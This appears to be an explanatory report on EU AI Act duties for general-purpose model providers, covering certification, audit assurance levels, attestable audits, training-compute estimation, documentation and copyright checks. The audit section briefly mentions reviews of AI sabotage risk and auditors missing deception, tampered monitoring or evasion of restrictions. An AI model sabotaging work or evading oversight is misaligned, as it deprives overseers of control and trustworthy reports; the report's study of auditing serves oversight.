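# Assessing general-purpose AI models for compliance with the EU AI Act, and what a single assessment before release can miss

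## What the AI Act requires of providers of general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies directly in every member state, though its parts take effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning the products and services that people use, and its rules for a system depend on what the system is used for. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as law enforcement and border control, and leaves the great majority of systems alone. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because these models have no single use to regulate, the duties fall on the companies that provide them.

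Many products can be built on one general-purpose model, and the companies building them need to understand the model to make their products safe and lawful. The most capable models may also pose dangers regardless of the product they are used in. The Act therefore sets duties for every provider, mostly about documentation and copyright, and adds heavier duties for providers of the most advanced models.

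### Models, systems and providers

Under Article 3 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. This definition gives developers nothing to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations.

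The Commission accepts that the rule of thumb can fail in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech may fall outside the definition even if it took 10^24 operations to train, because its task is too narrow. A smaller model that can perform a wide range of tasks falls inside it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

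The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system made up of a language model, a chat window and any other components around the model. AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, will usually be systems with a general-purpose model inside. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the firm must meet the rules for systems and the model's developer must meet the rules for models. A developer that puts its own model into its own chatbot must meet both.

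The provider is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether the model is free or paid. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission includes offering the model as a public download, through a programming interface, as a copy on a customer's servers or inside a mobile app. It also includes internal use if the process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union.

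The same duties apply wherever a provider is based, except that a company outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market (Article 54). If a developer supplies a model to a foreign customer who then brings a product to Europe, the Commission would still treat the developer as the provider, unless the developer had clearly ruled out distribution in the Union. In that case, the customer becomes the provider.

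The Commission treats a model that its original provider changes after launch as the same model. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long stage of training that builds general abilities, and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. Throughout that lifecycle, the provider must keep the documents current and continue to assess systemic risk. An assessment that stops on the day of release would therefore cover only the first part of the lifecycle.

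Other companies often modify models by fine-tuning, which means training them further on a smaller body of data. The Commission treats such a company as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Most fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission says few modifications may meet the test at present. A company whose modification meets the test must document only its changes and the training data it used for them, but it also takes on the heavier duties if the original model carried systemic risk.

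### The duties of every provider

Article 53 contains four main duties. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, or to national authorities;
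- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the reservations by which rights holders refuse to let others mine their works for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

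The documentation for authorities is more detailed than the information for downstream companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's architecture, training process, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers can keep this documentation on file until it is requested, but they must give downstream companies their information without being asked. That information focuses on what the companies need to use the model: its intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, and the technical means of integrating it.

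Open-source models get a partial exception. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information, need not prepare either set of documents or appoint a representative in the Union. The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly, so a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Charging for the model also rules out the exception, and the Commission counts it as charging if people can use the model only on the provider's own website and that website carries paid advertising. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

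### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the bar rises as the best models improve, and the Commission does not regard it as fixed.

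A model can enter this class by having high-impact capabilities, or by a Commission decision that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That is a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself and shifts the burden of proof, whereas the 10^23 figure is only Commission guidance.

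Companies plan large training runs and reserve computing power well ahead, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation before a run starts. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold for the presumption or learning that it will. The provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists and can be tested.

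With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It can offer actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission will consider how far the training compute exceeded the threshold, which should help the provider of a model that only just crossed it. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers that such a model still poses systemic risks and that safeguards are part of how the provider must manage them. The heavier duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's argument, they no longer apply, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

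The Commission can designate models that fall below the computation threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. It applies criteria from an annex to the Act, including a model's autonomy and use of tools. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. A provider whose model was designated on the annex criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

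These rules rely on training computation, which the Commission calls "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose this measure for its own guidance largely because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Act requires the Commission to change the thresholds when advances in algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25.

### The heavier duties

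Providers of models with systemic risk must meet all the requirements of Article 53 and four more in Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

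Article 55 does not specify a benchmark, a passing score, or a limit on acceptable risk. A provider could read it and still not know which tests to run or when it has run enough.

### The Code of Practice

Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in that detail. The code for general-purpose models was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and other interested groups. It has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation required under Article 53, and the Copyright chapter explains how to develop the required policy. The Safety and Security chapter is the most relevant to testing, but it applies only to the few providers whose models fall under Article 55.

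Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means.

Some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

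### When the duties apply, and what changed in 2026

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of Chapter V begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For the first year, then, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. The AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the Commission's "first tool of choice" even after August 2026. Formal powers, such as fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, are for cases when the dialogues are not enough.

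The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle. A provider that released a model in early 2025 therefore seems to have until August 2027 to comply, even if it has updated the model many times since. Providers also need not retrain older models if retraining is impossible or the necessary information about the training data no longer exists, as long as they disclose and justify the gap.

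In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus does not suspend or defer the obligations of providers of general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and it left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

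Because of the delay, model providers must already supply the information that system makers need to meet their own duties, but the most demanding of those duties will not apply for another year or more.

A few of the changes do affect model providers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act that would give it general validity across the Union; it now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. (Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, apparently a leftover.) The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and products covered by other EU safety laws. A company that offers a chatbot built on its own model will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both the chatbot and the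 model. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial if those systems were on the market before August 2026.

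## What it would mean to certify a model as compliant

The AI Act provides no certificate for general-purpose AI models. A provider can place even a model with systemic risk on the EU market without prior approval from an authority or outside body, though the Commission can investigate afterwards and fine the provider. The idea of a certificate comes from the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

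### Certification of high-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. EU product law already relied on such procedures, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI Act's version as part of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules.

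The procedure depends on what the system is for. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own systems in most of the sensitive areas that the Act lists, including recruitment and law enforcement. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written at the Commission's request) or, where available, the common specifications that can be used instead. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such checks, must examine the technical documentation and the provider's quality management.

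AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, goes through the product's existing procedure. Under the Digital Omnibus's new wording, that procedure must also cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the provider's quality management. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer can do so only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements.

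Once the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking, registers the system in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years. If a notified body was involved, it issues a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, the certificate is valid for at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the sensitive uses, and it can be extended after a re-assessment. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one.

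Even here, outside certification is less common than the CE marking might suggest. Providers of recruitment software apply the marking based on their own assessment.

Chapter V has none of these steps. Model providers need no notified body or CE marking, and they hold no certificate that expires. No rule requires the original provider to seek new approval after a substantial modification. Instead, providers have continuing duties, which the Commission supervises. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is also to carry out pre-market assessment of AI systems that the AI Office supervises and that need a third-party check. It could therefore have to approve a product that a company built on its own model, without having the power to certify the model itself.

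### Three ways to show compliance

Without a certificate, the provider of a model with systemic risk still has to convince the Commission that it meets its duties. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published", comply with a harmonised standard once one exists, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

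Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties it covers. The authority must treat a provider that follows the standard as compliant with those duties unless the authority can show otherwise. In a reply that the European Ombudsman published, the Commission described product manufacturers who rely on these standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

The Code of Practice has a weaker effect. According to the Omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which is why the EU dropped the formal act that would have approved them. A provider must follow the Code as well as sign it. This route differs from the third mostly in the argument the provider has to make. A provider that follows the Code can base its argument on a method that the Commission has already judged adequate, while one that chooses its own method must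 also, as the European Commission explains, argue that the method is adequate.

Providers cannot yet use the route with the strongest legal effect, which is to follow a harmonised standard. Such a standard starts with a formal request from the Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* page, the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC then draft it, hold an enquiry and take a formal vote. The Commission reviews the result, and the standard provides a presumption of conformity only when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

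The standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act concern high-risk systems, and they have run late. The Omnibus cited the delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that one standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, later became applicable, on 14 October 2026.

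Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported in November that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models so that it could first test the Code in practice. As a result, companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030. On that timetable, the Code would have to serve in place of a standard for about five years without having a standard's legal effect.

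### What the certificate would cover

Suppose the EU did create a certificate for these models. Somebody would have to decide what it attached to.

The most exact option is to certify one set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any of those numbers changes, would identify exactly which model the certificate covered. However, providers often make small changes to models already on the market, and each change to the weights would require a new certificate.

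The Commission's own unit, everything that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run, is much broader. The European Commission explains that it chose this unit for legal certainty, because nobody can yet draw a good line between changes that matter and changes that do not. A release with a new name may therefore be an old model in law, and an outsider may need confidential details of its training to tell. This works reasonably well for continuing duties. It would work badly for a certificate, which would extend to versions that did not exist when the tests took place. (The Code does let providers do less work on a model they can show to be similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, but that requires an argument about the particular model.)

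A certificate could instead cover the deployed product. The main reason to look beyond the weights is that a model with the same weights can behave quite differently depending on its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use and what it remembers about a user (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). If the provider relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, the findings may no longer apply. An auditor also can't assess the product by adding up the results for each part. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the same harm when other software has it carry out a long task through a chain of tools, and a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

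Brundage and colleagues would go further and audit the whole company. AI developers keep many models and variants, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship chatbot has good controls and still miss a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company. Similarly, a company may protect its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly secured, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards.

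That is a good argument for auditing companies, but a certificate for a company would be less useful to its customers. A software firm choosing between two models needs to know how each of them behaves, and evidence that both developers have sensible procedures would not be enough to choose between them.

The duties in Article 55 of the Act apply to different things. Evaluation concerns the model, cybersecurity covers both the model and its physical infrastructure, and incident reporting depends on how the company works. A certificate of full compliance would have to combine evidence on all three, some of which could go out of date within days and some of which might hold for a year.

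### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Even with the narrowest certificate, which covers one set of weights, customers who use the model over the internet have no direct way to check that they are getting those weights, because they see only the model's replies. The provider could have swapped in a cheaper version after the audit, or an engineer could have deployed the wrong file by mistake.

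It is difficult for an auditor to inspect the weights on the provider's servers because providers do not want to hand over their weights, and auditors do not want to hand over test questions that a provider could train its model on. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, an encrypted area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a statement about which software is running there, using a secret key that nobody can extract.

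The audit then works as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts from publicly inspectable software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that the key comes from that software.
2. The provider and the auditor each check the statement. The provider then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests.
3. The environment runs the tests and releases only an overall score. It publishes a signed record that ties the score to the hash of the model and the hash of the tests.
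4. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another sealed environment, which compares the model's hash with the published record and stops if they differ.
5. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the customer's prompt, the reply, the model and its score. The customer could show this statement to a regulator if the reply exposed a flaw in the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that they compressed to fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models. The two versions gave toxic replies about equally often (2.4% and 2.6%).

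The method worked, but the sealed environment produced fewer than two tokens (fragments of words) per second, against 202 on the GPU. Its output cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for ordinary processors without the sealed environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with the same security features to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. At the time of their work, however, those features did not extend across several GPUs, and the largest models do not fit on one.

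Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found attacks on several products of this type. Running the audit on hardware from different makers would help customers trust the score, but it would give a thief more chances to steal the model or the tests, since breaking into one system would be enough.

The design allows a provider to audit a compressed copy of a model and deploy the full model, with a signed record proving that the copy came from the full model. The record does not prove that the two behave alike, and in the prototype's own results their general knowledge scores differed by more than seven points.

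The design also suits fixed tests that a program can score. Article 55 requires adversarial testing too, and a person improvising attacks cannot supply a finished script beforehand. The proposal would not improve a poor test, but it offers much better evidence than a provider's promise that the model has not been swapped.

### What an auditor could conclude

Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence an audit can justify. They propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check the claims and practices of leading AI companies anywhere, but they do not offer this as a way of applying the AI Act. The risks these audits would cover overlap heavily with those in the Code of Practice. By the researchers' comparison, the Code fully includes misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly includes harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

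They define four AI Assurance Levels. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access through a programming interface and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skilled work to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
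| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, safety documents and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
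| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues treat the upper two levels as research goals, and the dates for those levels assume that large investments begin soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Brundage and colleagues consider that review one of the first level 1 audits.

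The jump from level 1 to level 2 matters most for a compliance certificate. At level 1, the auditor largely relies on the company's own account of how it works, so the findings apply to little beyond the system tested. The auditor could report that a few weeks of testing had found nothing alarming, which is useful but falls well short of establishing compliance. At level 2, the auditor checks a sample of the company's records, repeats some of its tests, and confirms that the audited model is the deployed one. One way to confirm this is to compare statistical patterns in their output, which is cheaper than using a sealed environment but less conclusive. With this evidence, the auditor could begin to judge whether the provider had done the work that Article 55 requires.

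### Whether a certificate would help

Providers want a certificate because Article 55 sets no passing score, so a provider that has spent a great deal on testing may still learn later that the Commission considers the testing inadequate. A recognised standard would settle at least part of what counts as adequate in advance. According to the Omnibus, standards for high-risk systems should reduce legal uncertainty, repeated testing and costs. Standards for models would presumably do much the same.

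Customers, insurers and public buyers would benefit from being able to compare models, which they mostly cannot do now. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually work under confidential contracts with different terms, and that public reports often leave out the methods. Companies' internal audits are no substitute because, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?*, outsiders do not regard them as independent and rarely see the results. Certification could also shift the cost of testing from regulators to the companies, an advantage that Schnabl and colleagues claim for their method.

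People may, however, trust a certificate more than the evidence justifies. Verma and colleagues point out that AI auditing lacks the standardised tools and metrics that financial auditors have. If companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that wants more work also has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues note that this arrangement has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They recommend requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, urgently looking for other ways to pay them, and creating a body to audit the auditors. They also recommend that every audit report state its assurance level and assumptions. That would help careful readers, but many buyers will look only for the certificate, and they could easily mistake a level 1 audit of one product for approval of the company.

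The criteria could also go out of date. A standard takes years to write, and Bertuzzi warned that technical advances could make standards for these models less relevant. The class of models with systemic risk changes as the state of the art advances, so a fixed set of tests could soon be too easy. The Code is more flexible, because the Commission will consider updating it at least every two years, and sooner if there is an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm.

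One reply is to specify methods in the standard rather than particular tests. The European Commission, in its request for the high-risk standards, describes such standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". A standard for models could require a provider to use the best available tests and justify its choice. That standard would stay current for longer, but two certified providers might have used quite different tests, and customers would find it much harder to compare them.

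Brundage and colleagues instead propose "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already have similar rules. But AI models change far more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should count as material. The Commission could not set this threshold either when it decided what counts as one model.

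Live certification would make false assurance less likely, but it would give providers less of the legal certainty they want. A provider with a valid certificate could lose it the next day by giving its model a new tool. The alternative, a certificate that stays valid while the product changes, would be convenient for the provider but of little use to anyone relying on it.

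## Which duties can be checked by testing and which cannot

Most of the duties in Chapter V concern what a provider does, and only a few concern how its model behaves. A tester with unlimited access to the model but none to the company could not tell whether the provider has a copyright policy, keeps the model's weights secure or reports serious incidents. The table shows what evidence would come closest to establishing whether a provider has met each duty.

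| Duty | Main evidence | What testing the model adds | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission of a model above the compute threshold | Records of training runs and hardware use | Almost nothing | Which computation contributed to the model's capabilities |
| Technical documentation for authorities | The documents, and the training records behind them | A check on reported scores, inputs and outputs | Whether the account is detailed enough |
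| Information for downstream companies | The documents, and the provider's replies to requests | A check on stated abilities and limits | Whether a customer could understand the model from it |
| Copyright policy | The policy, and an audit of how the provider collects and filters data | Occasional proof that the model trained on a particular text | Whether the use was lawful |
| Public summary of training content | The summary, compared with the provider's own list of datasets | Occasional proof of an omission | Whether the summary is "sufficiently detailed" |
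| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Test records, and a repeat of the tests | A great deal | Whether the methods reflect the state of the art |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | The provider's risk assessments, and tests of its safeguards | Evidence about abilities and safeguards | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Reporting serious incidents | Incident logs, compared with reports to the AI Office | Very little | Whether the model's part in an event makes it reportable |
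| Cybersecurity | A review of the company's systems, and attempts to break into them | Very little | Which attackers the provider should be able to keep out |

### Estimating training computation

Training computation decides whether the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Nobody can read the figure off the model's answers, so the provider has to estimate it. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the guidelines from the European Commission offer an approximation:

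C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

- A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^25.
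- A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data comes to 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and developers usually count only those active parameters. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the figure in the first example would fall to 3.6 × 10^24.

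The formula also covers only the tokens that the model trains on. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model first writes many answers, which are then scored. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the computation for three steps in this stage: writing the answers, running them through a reference copy of the model, and updating the model. The first two steps each take two operations per parameter per token and the update takes six, for a total of about ten.

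The European Commission says providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. So does the computation used to train any models whose weights the developer merged into the new one. Evaluations, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic data do not count.

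When a new model is distilled from a "parent" model, meaning that it learns from the parent's outputs, the compute used to train the parent does not count toward the new model's total. This exclusion is generous, because a developer could use 10^26 operations to train the parent and count only the compute used to generate its outputs and train the new model on them.

Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

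The utilisation figure can change the estimated total considerably. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, applied the Commission's method stage by stage. For the larger model, using utilisation values measured while training the smaller one gave a total about 2.2 times as high as assuming 30% throughout. The model was far below the threshold either way, at 4.6 × 10^23. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates other companies' training from outside, assumes utilisation of only 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning.

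The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

An inspector with access to the records can compare the two methods. The 400-billion-parameter example would need at least ten million chip-hours even if every H100 ran at its quoted peak speed throughout. If the logs showed six million, either the logs or the description of the model would be wrong. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses such comparisons along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. These checks still rely heavily on records and people inside the industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*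 (2026) found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to verify reported computation or to confirm that a developer had disclosed all its runs.

Even with an exact figure, people could disagree about which models belong in the heavier class. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the threshold excludes inference, the computation a model uses while answering, even though a smaller model can often do better by working longer on each question. The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the heavier duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 within a few years. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold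 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### Complete documents and true documents

An official can easily check that a provider has completed its documentation by going through the Code of Practice's form field by field. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* also requires signatories to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after release, and to answer downstream companies' requests within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. Officials can check both duties using only files and dates.

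Checking that the documents are true is much harder. A tester can confirm what kinds of input a model accepts, repeat the evaluations the provider reports and, with a copy of the weights, count the parameters. But the amount of training data and the energy used in training cannot be reliably inferred from the model's behaviour. An inspector would need job logs, dataset inventories and electricity bills, most of which come from the company under inspection. The Code requires signatories to control the quality of their documentation and protect it from unintended changes, but this does little to prevent deliberate falsehood.

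The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after it gained its powers, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies. These channels may be better than written requests at exposing false documents, because an engineer who worked on a training run may know that the official account of it is wrong.

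### What the public summary reveals

The training-content summary is the one piece of Article 53 evidence that every provider must show to the public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for different amounts of detail depending on where the data came from:

| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
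| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, meaning more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and the types of content covered |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled (collected automatically) | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
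| Users of its products | Whether it trained on their data, and which products the data came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. All providers must also describe how they respected opt-outs from data mining and what they did to remove illegal content.

Providers report the total amount of training text in one of three bands: under a billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. One model in the middle band could have trained on ten thousand times as much text as another. Providers do not have to disclose how much of the mix came from each source, because the Commission wanted to protect those proportions as confidential business information.

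The list of domains also doesn't have to include websites whose pages come from a public dataset, such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A provider that downloads a copy can name the archive without listing the websites in it. A newspaper could therefore have thousands of articles in the training data even if its domain doesn't appear in a complete and accurate summary. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

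The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. It will not go through the training data work by work to check whether specific content was used, so rights holders have to pursue that question themselves, for example in court.

Orr (2026) objects to such laws more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that disclosing a dataset's composition leaves out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped it. Two companies could start from the same archive and filter it quite differently.

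### Checking copyright compliance

An official can confirm that a provider has a copyright policy by reading it, but checking whether the provider follows it requires knowing what its crawlers and engineers did.

Website owners have some of the evidence. A server log records the time of each request, the page requested, and the visitor's internet address and stated name. Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers are asked not to visit. If a provider's crawler collected those pages anyway, the log is good evidence that the provider ignored the request. The log cannot show whether the provider trained a model on them, because the provider may have discarded them or used them only for a search engine. A crawler can also give a false name, and the log will have no record of the provider if it got the pages from someone else's archive.

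An auditor could learn more from the provider's own records. They could draw a random sample of pages from the final training set, find out when each was collected, and check whether the site's robots.txt file allowed crawling that day. This requires access to the dataset and an archive of old robots.txt files, neither of which an outsider normally has.

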